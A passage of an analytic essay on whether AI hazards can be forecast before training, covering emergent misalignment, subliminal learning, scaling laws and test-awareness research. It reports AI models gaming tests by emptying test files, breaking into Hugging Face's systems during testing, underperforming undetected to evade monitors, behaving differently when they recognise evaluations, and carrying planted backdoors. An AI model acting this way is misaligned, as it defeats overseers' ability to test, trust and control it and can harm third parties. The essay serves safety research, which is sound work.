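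One of their examples, which they call trivial, resembles a safety guarantee. In Rule 110, the pattern white, black, white, black, white can never appear after the starting row. Five neighbouring cells depend on only seven cells in the row above, so checking 128 cases proves this for every later row without predicting the rows themselves. The proof works even though they describe Rule 110 as the only one of the 256 rules that anyone has proved irreducible, on the grounds that it can carry out any computation. Wolfram is more cautious, since the ability to run any computation does not determine how long a particular one takes.

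Coarse descriptions are not always available, however. Israeli and Goldenfeld found none for 16 rules, including Rule 30, and did not know whether this was due to a lack of computing power or something deeper. Even Rule 30 has some regularity. If every starting row is equally likely, each later cell is black exactly half the time, because flipping the leftmost starting cell that can affect it always flips its colour. But this average over starting rows doesn't settle what happens in the column below a single black starting cell.

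Some writers infer directly from irreducibility that agents are unpredictable. Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, argues that any truly autonomous system raises undecidable questions about its future behaviour. Even if that is true, other questions about the same system may have easy answers. The paper's formal definition of irreducibility is also flawed, because no program that can run for arbitrarily long meets it. The definition requires the shortest description of a program's output, given the input, to be about as long as the number of steps the program takes. But the program's own text is enough to reproduce the output from the input, and that text stays the same length however long the program runs.

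### Which summaries of training are predictable

Wolfram expects no general mathematical science of machine learning, though he accepts that large systems show smooth training curves. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that such a science is already emerging. They compare training to water flowing through a pipe. The path of turbulent water is extremely difficult to calculate, but a single number based on the pipe's width and the water's speed, density and viscosity predicts whether the flow will be turbulent.

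Scaling laws are one regularity in training, and another involves the step size η. The network's error can be pictured as a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights. When each step uses all the data, the curvature in the landscape's most sharply curved direction typically rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. With η = 0.01, it settles near 200. Developers choose η before training, so they can predict this value without knowing any of the final weights.

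These successes do not yet amount to a forecast of hazards. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no one has found simple laws for most large-scale statistics of networks. They also place a model's capabilities, personality and goals at the level of description furthest from their theory. Someone who can predict the error and the curvature may still be unable to predict whether an agent will tamper with its tests.

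### Coarse and fine-grained hazards in the coding agent

The coding agent's lab can't predict the final weights, but it has a much better chance of predicting whether the agent will learn to pass the tests, because it can measure how often the starting model already passes them. If that model sometimes passes, training can make passing more common, but if it never does, there may be nothing to reinforce, and it would be unwise to forecast rapid improvement.

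An agent can pass the tests by repairing the code or by emptying the test files. The question of which becomes its habit is also coarse, because it concerns a tendency across thousands of attempts. The answer depends partly on facts the lab knows, such as whether the agent can write to the test files. Irreducibility does not rule out a forecast here, but a reliable one may not exist.

Other hazards depend on details. A fault that appears only when a bug report contains one rare phrase would barely change the agent's average behaviour, but an attacker might look for that phrase. The comparison with a gas also fails in one important respect because, unlike a single molecule, a single command can do serious damage, such as deleting a database.

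Over a long period of use, however, a rare event can become predictable even though its timing is not. Suppose that an agent with access to live data issues a destructive command once in every 100,000 commands on average, and that each command is independent of the others. The chance of at least one such command in a million is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.99995.

The lab would not know this rate before training, and real commands are not independent. But it could work out that even a very low rate would make a deletion almost certain, without predicting which command would cause it.

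## What was found only after training, and what testing missed

The best evidence for the practical version of Premise 1, that prediction is beyond present science, comes from results that surprised AI researchers. Their surprise shows that they did not foresee the results, but supporting Premise 1 requires showing that nobody could have foreseen them with the knowledge of the time. People fail to foresee many things only because they never ask about them.

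### Insecure code and praise for dictators

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes that users had not requested. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 6,000 examples of insecure code are enough to make an aligned model praise dictators and recommend crimes. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour that appears after training on data with a narrow flaw.

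*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code or in models trained on insecure code requested as teaching material. The code in this second comparison group had the same kind of flaws as the code in the harmful dataset, so a reviewer who read only the code could not have told the two datasets apart.

Other kinds of data have similar effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained narrowly on medicine, finance or sports with 168 questions from outside those fields, collecting eight answers to each. The shares of misaligned answers were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%, respectively. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this area, reports a smaller effect from harmless data about aesthetic preferences, with 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) counted as misaligned. If that result holds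 up, removing harmful examples from a dataset will not reliably prevent misalignment.

It is less clear that no one could have foreseen the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) calls the original finding surprising, but forecasts recorded before the experiment would be better evidence than a judgement made after it. The same paper suggests that narrow training erodes the model's earlier alignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* instead traces the misbehaviour to a pattern of internal activity that the model had before fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model without that fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

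Both explanations came after the experiment, so a reviewer in 2024 would probably have missed the danger. But if the second explanation is right, part of the cause was already in the starting weights, and the coding agent's lab has its own starting weights before training. This does not settle whether analysts can now use such knowledge to forecast the effect.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

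Cloud and colleagues found a case in which a careful reader of the training data would see nothing wrong. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for a particular animal, and had it write lists of numbers. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a filter then removed the 23–38% of the data that broke the required format, and each "student" model trained on 10,000 of the remaining samples. The students picked up the teacher's trait even though the numbers never mentioned it. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning, and also found it when the training data was code or written reasoning.

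The teacher and student must start from the same weights, as *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains. A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that fine-tuning gives the teacher its trait by moving the shared starting weights a small distance Δ. Let g be the gradient of the model's output on some input, which measures how the output responds to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·Δ. If the student takes one training step to reduce the difference, its weights move by

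η(g·Δ)g.

The part of this step that lies along the teacher's own change is proportional to

η(g·Δ)².

A square is never negative, so the step cannot take the student away from the teacher in that direction, whatever the input is about. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights. It also assumes that the student copies the teacher's numerical outputs, but the students in the experiment learned from text. Some teachers also got their trait from a prompt rather than from training.

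Anyone who knew calculus could have done this calculation before the experiment, and in 2015 Hinton and colleagues had already described training one network to copy another. Researchers could therefore have foreseen that subliminal learning was possible, but they didn't. The calculation doesn't predict how strong the effect will be or which traits will transfer.

Later work has found those details hard to establish. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes subliminal learning as apparently brittle, but finds that related traits form similar clusters across models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites a dispute over whether the effect is only an artifact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that restricts how the weights can change.

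The coding agent's lab may learn more from where its training data came from than from what the data contain. If an earlier agent with the same starting weights wrote some of the examples, the lab knows this before training and can replace them.

### A break-in during testing

In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 (a safety report published with the model), OpenAI wrote that its Sol model could find security flaws but had been unable to carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. That month, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

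The test results were a poor guide to what happened, but the break-in does not prove them wrong, because Sol took part alongside a stronger, unreleased model and Hugging Face's defences may have differed from those in the tests.

People outside OpenAI had better grounds for expecting the attack. Barry argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks already suggested that leading models could carry out this kind of attack. This made the ability foreseeable, though not when it would be used or against whom.

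OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the precautions that followed, including stricter isolation, encrypted checkpoints, monitoring that alerts people who can stop a task, and an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it. An engineer could have proposed all of these without knowing any model's weights. Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". The reason, which its August 2026 risk report had discussed, was greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

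Testing did reveal this hazard, but only by causing a loss to another company, which is too late for Premise 4.

### Abilities that the questions did not reach

A test can show that a model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way. After GPT-3's release, researchers took about two years to show widely that such models solve many more arithmetic problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. People can learn to use a model better without any change to its weights, so this issue is separate from the dispute over whether abilities emerge suddenly as models grow.

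Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can distinguish a safety test from real use. Earlier researchers had asked every model the same five questions, chosen for their performance on GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues instead chose up to five questions for each model from a list of twenty. They found that the fixed set had understated the ability by as much as 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The fixed set worked well for some models and badly for others, and they found no way to tell in advance which models it would work for.

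A model may also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could do badly on tests without being caught. Because it was following instructions, this is only weak evidence that it would do the same unprompted, but a low score is less reassuring if the testers could not detect deliberate underperformance.

### Models that recognize tests

Li and colleagues asked 12 models to rate how test-like each of 746 transcripts was. Of these, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where a score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Within each company's closed models, the newest scored highest. These scores measure how well models can recognize tests when asked directly, not how often they think about tests unprompted.

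Other figures are closer to measuring unprompted recognition. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from saying it was being tested in 20% of cases to 80% over training. A November 2026 essay, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), quotes a figure for Claude Mythos 5.2 based on the model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's tools indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

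OpenAI found that its o3 and later models reasoned more about matters such as grading during reinforcement learning meant to improve their capabilities. A lab that plans to train a coding agent against automatic tests for months therefore has some reason to expect the agent to pay attention to those tests.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on this conflicts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what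 the test was for made a large one. Right and wrong descriptions of the test's purpose shifted the results in opposite directions.

Claude Fable 5.2 may change its behaviour more than Fable 5.1 does when told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which adding one line, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%. The same line cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task over a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

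These results are worse for testers than a consistent bias, which a lab could correct for if every model behaved better in tests by the same amount. Hsu and Arnesen found models that looked less safe in tests than in use, while Fable 5.2 may look safer in tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator refused to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

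### Why the same behaviour can lead to different choices

Testing would have limits even if no model ever recognized a test. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine an AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Patients belong to five equally common types that nobody can observe, and two of these have blood pressure at a certain level. The AI has learned exactly how well each treatment works for patients as they normally are.

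A hospital then starts giving all patients a second drug, which puts them at that level. The AI must now rely on its world model, its internal picture of what causes what. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything in the original data but differ on how patients would respond at a blood pressure other than their usual one, which the data never show. This difference matters for the other three types, because the second drug changes their blood pressure.

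| Treatment | Good outcomes before the drug, both models | After the drug, first model | After the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with either model prescribes B before the change. Afterwards, an AI with the first model still prescribes B, but one with the second prescribes A, so watching the AI in the original setting cannot reveal which model it has.

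The observations narrow the possible range of the AI's estimate of B's advantage over A from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8, which still allows either choice. Bellot and colleagues prove that if observers know that part of the setting will change but have no information about how, they can never rule out any decision. If they know what will change, they can sometimes rule out decisions, especially if the new condition was already common in the original setting.

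The proofs assume an AI that always chooses what its world model rates best, which real language models do only roughly. Relaxing the assumptions generally widens the range. Observing the AI in several settings narrows it, and knowing which factors influence which others can narrow it too. The coding agent's lab knows some of these influences before training. But its tests may all run on isolated machines with invented data, and good behaviour there does not establish what the agent will do with a customer's live database.

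### Applying one standard to both premises

The record supports the practical version of Premise 1 for particular behaviours at particular dates. A review in 2024 would probably have missed emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. But lists of surprises leave out the predictions that came true, so they cannot show how often prediction fails. Outsiders also had reason to expect an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

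Testing is better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by training models and questioning them, as Premise 4 recommends. They found it because they asked about subjects far from the training data, and a lab that tested the same models only on code could have missed it. Testers, like reviewers, have to think of the right question, so Premise 3 is as much a reason to doubt a clean test report as to doubt a review before training.

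## Predicting capabilities and risks from scale

A list of surprises leaves out successful predictions, many of which concern scale. Developers train several small models, measure how performance changes with size, data or computing power, and extend the trend to a larger model they have not yet trained. This evidence is available before the large run begins, so a review held then could examine it. A defender of Premise 1 could fairly object that this method does not derive behaviour from a design, since it requires training the small models first.

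### How a scaling law works

Developers are best at forecasting the loss, which is the error that pretraining reduces. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss on each token in a text is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token. These losses are averaged over a long text, and a lower average is better.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses this formula:

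L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes, because even a perfect model could not predict every next word. The term aC^b is the part of the loss that compute can reduce. Because b is negative, every tenfold increase in compute shrinks this part by the same factor.

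Suppose a developer plans a large run and first trains three small models with a millionth, a hundred-thousandth and a ten-thousandth of its compute. Their losses (invented for this example) are 2.991, 2.581 and 2.256. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.410 and the second by 0.325, which is 0.793 times as much. If the formula holds, each further reduction will be 0.793 times the one before. The planned run requires four more tenfold increases, which should lower the loss by about 0.26, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.13, to a final loss of about 1.50.

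Suppose chance had raised the middle measurement by 0.01, to 2.591. The same calculation would give 1.38, so the forecast error is twelve times the measurement error. Real forecasters fit the curve to more than three runs, but *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) also warns that extrapolation compounds small errors.

Lourie and colleagues mainly found that small models need careful tuning before a scaling law appears. Developers choose settings such as the step size before training, and a bad choice spoils the result. With 4 combinations of settings for each model size, the researchers saw no scaling law. With 64 they saw an imprecise one, and only with 256 did they get an accurate one. Larger models were less sensitive to these settings. The share of combinations that came close to the best possible loss rose from 7.9% for models with 4 million weights to 28.1% for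 models with 134 million. A forecast may therefore fail because the small models were badly tuned, rather than because the large one was unpredictable.

### What OpenAI forecast about GPT-4

OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. The forecast used none of the run's partial results, and it was accurate.

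OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would solve HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Automatic tests score the answers, as they do for the coding agent. OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) over a group of problems falls roughly as a power of training compute, and extrapolated this trend from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Staff registered forecasts for six groups of problems, sorted by difficulty, before GPT-4 finished training. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

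The forecasts left out the 15 hardest problems. Small models solve such problems too rarely for anyone to estimate their pass rates, so there is no trend to extend. This is a serious gap for safety reviewers, who are mostly interested in capabilities that earlier models lacked.

Trends can also reverse. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out, larger models had done worse than smaller ones. GPT-4 did much better, so extending the trend would have given the wrong direction. The report also gives no advance forecast of GPT-4's exam results, which included a score around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, up from around the bottom 10% for GPT-3.5.

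### Why a low loss leaves abilities open

Loss is an average over every token in a text, and an important ability may affect very few of them. Suppose learning some skill raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 90%, but only at one position in 10,000. The loss at those positions falls by about 4.5, while the average falls by 0.00045, too little to notice on a loss curve. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, make the related point that two models with the same average loss can have quite different losses on individual tokens and so, perhaps, different abilities.

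The text used to measure loss can also change which pretraining data looks better. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models pretrained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, using a question-answering test called CoQA. The RedPajama models seemed to reach good scores sooner when they measured loss on C4, but the C4 models did when they measured it on computer code.

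The link between loss and ability is much tighter if the training data stay the same. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models of different sizes performed equally well on various tasks if they had the same loss, data and architecture. If an existing model with the same data and architecture has already reached the loss a developer forecasts for a new one, the developer can test the existing model. But developers of frontier models usually aim for a lower loss than any earlier model has reached, and then there is no such model to test.

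### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

The best-known argument against forecasting from scale is that some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper argues that nobody can predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, a lab could forecast a model's loss perfectly and still not foresee them.

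Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. They argued that all-or-nothing scores can make steady progress look sudden. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains that they did not object to the scores themselves.

Suppose an answer is 50 tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right 90% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of a correct answer is

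0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005.

At 98% accuracy per token, the chance of getting all 50 tokens right is 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. A chart of correct answers would stay almost flat and then rise sharply, even though per-token accuracy rose by only eight percentage points. Someone tracking per-token accuracy could have anticipated the jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that underlying measures, such as the probability of each token, follow smooth, predictable curves.

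Even if this reply is right, the jump can still be harmful, because the measure that matters in practice may really be all-or-nothing, as Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. An attack on a computer system either succeeds or fails, even if the attacker's success rate per step rose smoothly. But if the smooth measure exists, a lab can extrapolate it and use it to calculate the sudden one, so a sudden jump does not by itself show that an ability was unforeseeable.

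Sometimes there is no useful smooth measure. Snell and colleagues scored models by the probability each model assigned to the correct answer, and still saw jumps on two standard benchmarks, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Du and colleagues found abilities that appeared only once the loss fell below a threshold, whichever kind of score they used.

A smooth score can also measure the wrong thing. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) argues that a score that averages the errors in the digits of a sum tells researchers little about whether a model is learning to add. For 10 + 11, the answers 22 and 31 get the same score because each has one digit off by one, although 22 misses by 1 and 31 misses by 10.

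*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) argues that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because a forecaster has to predict the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose that as a model grows, the probability it gives to the right answer rises from 0.2 to 0.3, while the probability it gives to one wrong option rises from 0.1 to 0.35. The model then goes from passing the question to failing it.

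Randomness in training also makes capabilities harder to predict. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random starting conditions. On some tasks, the results fell into two clusters, one good and one bad, even with a continuous score. Based on these results, the best possible forecast for such an ability would be the probability that a given training run produces it.

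The choice of score therefore seems to explain some, but not all, reported cases of emergence. Neither side of the dispute gives a lab a reason to skip the forecast. The lab has to check whether a smooth measure exists for each ability it is worried about.

### Forecasting scores on particular tasks

In 2025, the evidence was fairly discouraging. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the other tasks, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend. Small changes in method also mattered. Scores on CommonsenseQA followed a clean scaling law in one group's experiments but not in another's, even though the two groups used some of the same training data.

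The hardest case is a task on which every existing model scores at the level of guesswork. Snell and colleagues attacked it with fine-tuning. A weak model that fails a task when prompted may manage it after training on examples, and the more examples it gets, the weaker the model can be. Write L for a model's pretraining loss and D for the number of examples. They modelled the score as

score = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

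where B is the score from guessing and E(D) is the loss at which the ability first appears. They measured how E(D) moves as D shrinks, then extended the curve to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. On four benchmarks, this located the threshold to within 0.1 units of loss. In some cases it predicted abilities that needed up to four times as much compute as any model used in the fit. That is a short distance compared with OpenAI's factor of a thousand, but Snell and colleagues were forecasting from models that could not yet do the task at all.

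van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get further by giving the models hints. A hint may be the first part of a worked solution, or a stronger model may influence which words the weaker one chooses. Scores rise smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that score near zero without it, and more help acts much like more scale. The forecaster fits one curve to both and then sets the help to zero.

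With a stronger model as the helper, they fitted the curve to models from one family trained with at most 10²⁰ operations. They then forecast how a model trained with 10²³ operations would score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and came within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across all their model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

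Ordinary fits can be very inaccurate because many different curves fit a series of near-zero scores. An ordinary fit to the two smallest models in one family forecast a score of almost 100% for the largest, which scored 12%. With hints, the error fell to 3 percentage points.

These tests used existing models, although the forecasters left the larger ones out of the fit. The method needs problems with known solutions, and van Adrichem and colleagues have not tried it on safety tests or on agents. It is also less accurate without repeated small runs. On the GSM8K problems, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 when most compute levels had only the original run.

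Other recent methods work only once training has begun. Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to extend other models' learning curves, with an average error of 1.99 points over 66 tasks, against 3.56 for a standard formula. The network needs data from the first 20% of the run, so it could help a lab decide when to test its checkpoints but not whether to start training. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a model's predictions match an expert's written solution. They used this measure on early checkpoints to extrapolate across an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of other methods.

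A model's final score also depends on what developers do after pretraining. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used data from thousands of public models to estimate the score that 98% of fine-tuned models should not exceed at each level of pretraining compute. This estimate is more useful for a safety review than an average score because it indicates how much ability somebody could get out of a base model.

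On four of six benchmarks, a line fitted to older models also fit the next generation, with the share of models below it within two percentage points of the target. On difficult mathematics problems, the line kept moving up as developers found better ways to train models with the same pretraining compute, so a ceiling estimated from last year's methods can be too low.

### From abilities to tendencies

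All these forecasts concern capability, meaning what a model can do when somebody makes it try. Many hazards depend on propensity, which is what a model tends to do unprompted. The coding agent is able to empty a test file, as any competent programmer is, but the lab is worried about whether it will do so.

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure propensity separately. They gave models simulated tasks with two tools, one safe and one that broke the rules, and told them that either would do the job. The safe tool kept returning errors while messages put the model under pressure, for example with a deadline. OpenAI's o4-mini had a propensity score of 15.8% when the harmful tool's name made the harm obvious and 59.3% when the same tool had a harmless-sounding name, although the warnings about its consequences were the same.

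Renaming a tool does not change what a model can do, so a capability forecast could not have predicted this difference. Sehwag and colleagues also found that a model's general capability had little connection with its propensity for unsafe actions. The scenarios were artificial and the models are now old, but the result is a reason not to treat a forecast of capability as a forecast of behavior.

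### Do risks have scaling laws of their own?

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes measuring each risk separately. For a model of size N, let B(N) be the effort needed to bring one kind of misbehaviour down to a fixed target. Canale's hypothesis is that

B(N) = aN^α

with different values of a and α for different risks. If effort means computing power and α is 1, the cost of correction grows in proportion to the model. Below 1 it grows more slowly, and above 1 it grows faster and eventually becomes a heavy burden.

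In October 2026, Canale tested this in a pilot study with a preregistered method of analysis. The main experiments used Qwen2.5, a family of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Canale trained each model on corrective examples until it met the target and measured the compute this took. The risks were giving false answers, stating risky dispositions (such as a wish for power), and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with whatever view the user has just expressed. In a further experiment, Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger phrase, in models of up to 14 billion weights.

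| Risk | Estimated α | Interval used for the verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Cost grows more slowly than the model |
| Risky dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Cost grows more slowly than the model |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | No estimate | None | Undetermined |

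The largest model is 144 times the size of the smallest. With an exponent of 0.48, the compute needed to correct risky dispositions would grow only about elevenfold over that range. For sycophancy, two extra runs on the largest model changed the estimate to 0.83, but the result was still inconclusive.

The exponents describe how much it takes to fix a problem, which can change with scale differently from the problem itself. Before any correction, agreement with the user's view rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, while false answers fell from 53% to 12%. Risky dispositions stayed between 37% and 48% with no clear trend. In this family of models, whether "misalignment" gets worse with scale therefore depends on which of these problems is measured.

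The backdoor experiment is especially relevant to Premise 3. When the person correcting the model knew the trigger, 256 or fewer examples were enough to remove the behaviour at every model size. When the person didn't know the trigger, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. Canale cautions that the way the experiment planted the backdoor may have made it unusually persistent.

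The other results also have limits. Canale scored the first three risks with two-choice questions, so the models may have partly learned the format. The 2,000 test items on sycophancy came from only 55 underlying questions. Much of the large models' advantage on false answers came from starting closer to the target. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own starting error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 and the verdict became undetermined. A repeat with another model family, Qwen3, gave the same verdicts for false answers and dispositions, but the verdict for dispositions depended on the smallest model. Canale makes no claim about current frontier models.

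The cost of correction also rose more steeply among the larger models, so extending the curve is risky. Canale proves that this steepening is expected when a total combines several power laws. Suppose one kind of failure starts at 100 cases and grows as N^0.5, while another starts at 1 case and grows as N^1.5. From N = 1 to N = 10, the total rises from 101 to about 348, and a single power law through those two points gives about 14,000 cases at N = 10,000. The true total would be 1,010,000, nearly all of it from the kind of failure that started at 1 case.

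### The record of public forecasts

Forecasters can also extend trends across the whole industry, without access to any company's small runs. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) reports that horizons on its mostly software-related tasks double about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

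This trend suggests that an agent trained next year will be able to work through much longer tasks than today's, so the coding agent's lab can decide in advance how much of that work to let an agent do without supervision. But a time horizon does not describe what the model does in the half of cases where it fails, and two agents with the same horizon may fail in very different ways.

People's judgements have been less reliable than the trend lines. Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, underestimated progress by far, about as badly as the general public did. AI experts were closer but still too cautious, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath,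 a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

The forecasters mostly predicted the direction of progress correctly but underestimated its speed. For a safety review, that error is less serious than failing to anticipate an ability at all, because a lab can prepare early for something it expects late. But the 18 months of unusually fast progress count as roughly one observation, since whatever made one forecast too low probably affected the others. They therefore don't show that forecasts will always be too low.

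### Which hazards the coding agent's lab could forecast

Forecasts from scale work best for hazards that depend on an ability somebody already measures. If smaller agents can find some security flaws, the lab can probably estimate roughly how well the next, larger one will do. The estimate does not have to be exact, because an agent that can break into a third of the lab's practice targets needs the same isolation as one that can break into half.

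The lab would still have to be careful with these methods, because most of them forecast the results of pretraining and its run uses reinforcement learning. It could train smaller agents on the same tasks and check whether their scores follow a curve before relying on one to forecast the full run.

Scale is much less useful for predicting whether the agent will empty the test files instead of repairing the code. The lab could plot how often smaller agents do this, but Canale's results show that such trends differ between risks and may steepen at larger sizes. The lab could not plot a hidden reaction to one rare phrase unless somebody already knew the phrase. Nobody could have plotted emergent misalignment against model size before 2025, because nobody was asking models trained on insecure code about unrelated subjects, such as their views on dictators.

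## Predicting misbehaviour from the training data

Emergent misalignment surprised the researchers who first saw it. Researchers can now ask whether the training data are enough to predict it. Before fine-tuning, a lab has both the data and the model it plans to train. If someone can predict from these which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common, the practical version of Premise 1 is wrong for that kind of training.

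Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, directly tested whether misbehaviour can be predicted from the training data. In their benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, forecasters estimate the probability that fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make a particular failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy, meaningfully more common. The benchmark has more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

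### What counts as a failure

Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one failure in one subject. In the finance dataset, for instance, an assistant makes confident predictions about prices without admitting any doubt. AI models wrote these examples, and Chen and colleagues kept only those that an AI safety monitor would not flag. Six more datasets contain accurate answers about subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 come from two real collections of training conversations, and ten of those 16 datasets have flawed examples mixed in.

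To measure the actual effects, the researchers fine-tuned the models and tested them before and after with 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode. Each question had four options, exactly one of which was misaligned. Each model answered every question 20 times, and its score was the share of misaligned answers.

A failure mode "emerged" if the rise in this score passed two checks. A statistical test comparing the same questions before and after had to find a significant rise (p < 0.05). The average rise also had to exceed a threshold:

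τ = μ + Kσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes in the same model after fine-tuning on the six harmless datasets. The researchers chose K for each model so that harmless data would rarely cross the threshold. In an invented example, harmless data raise a model's sycophancy score by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and K is 3. A new dataset then has to raise the score by more than 1.7 points to cross the threshold. Without this check, a half-point shift could count as misalignment even though almost any fine-tuning might cause it.

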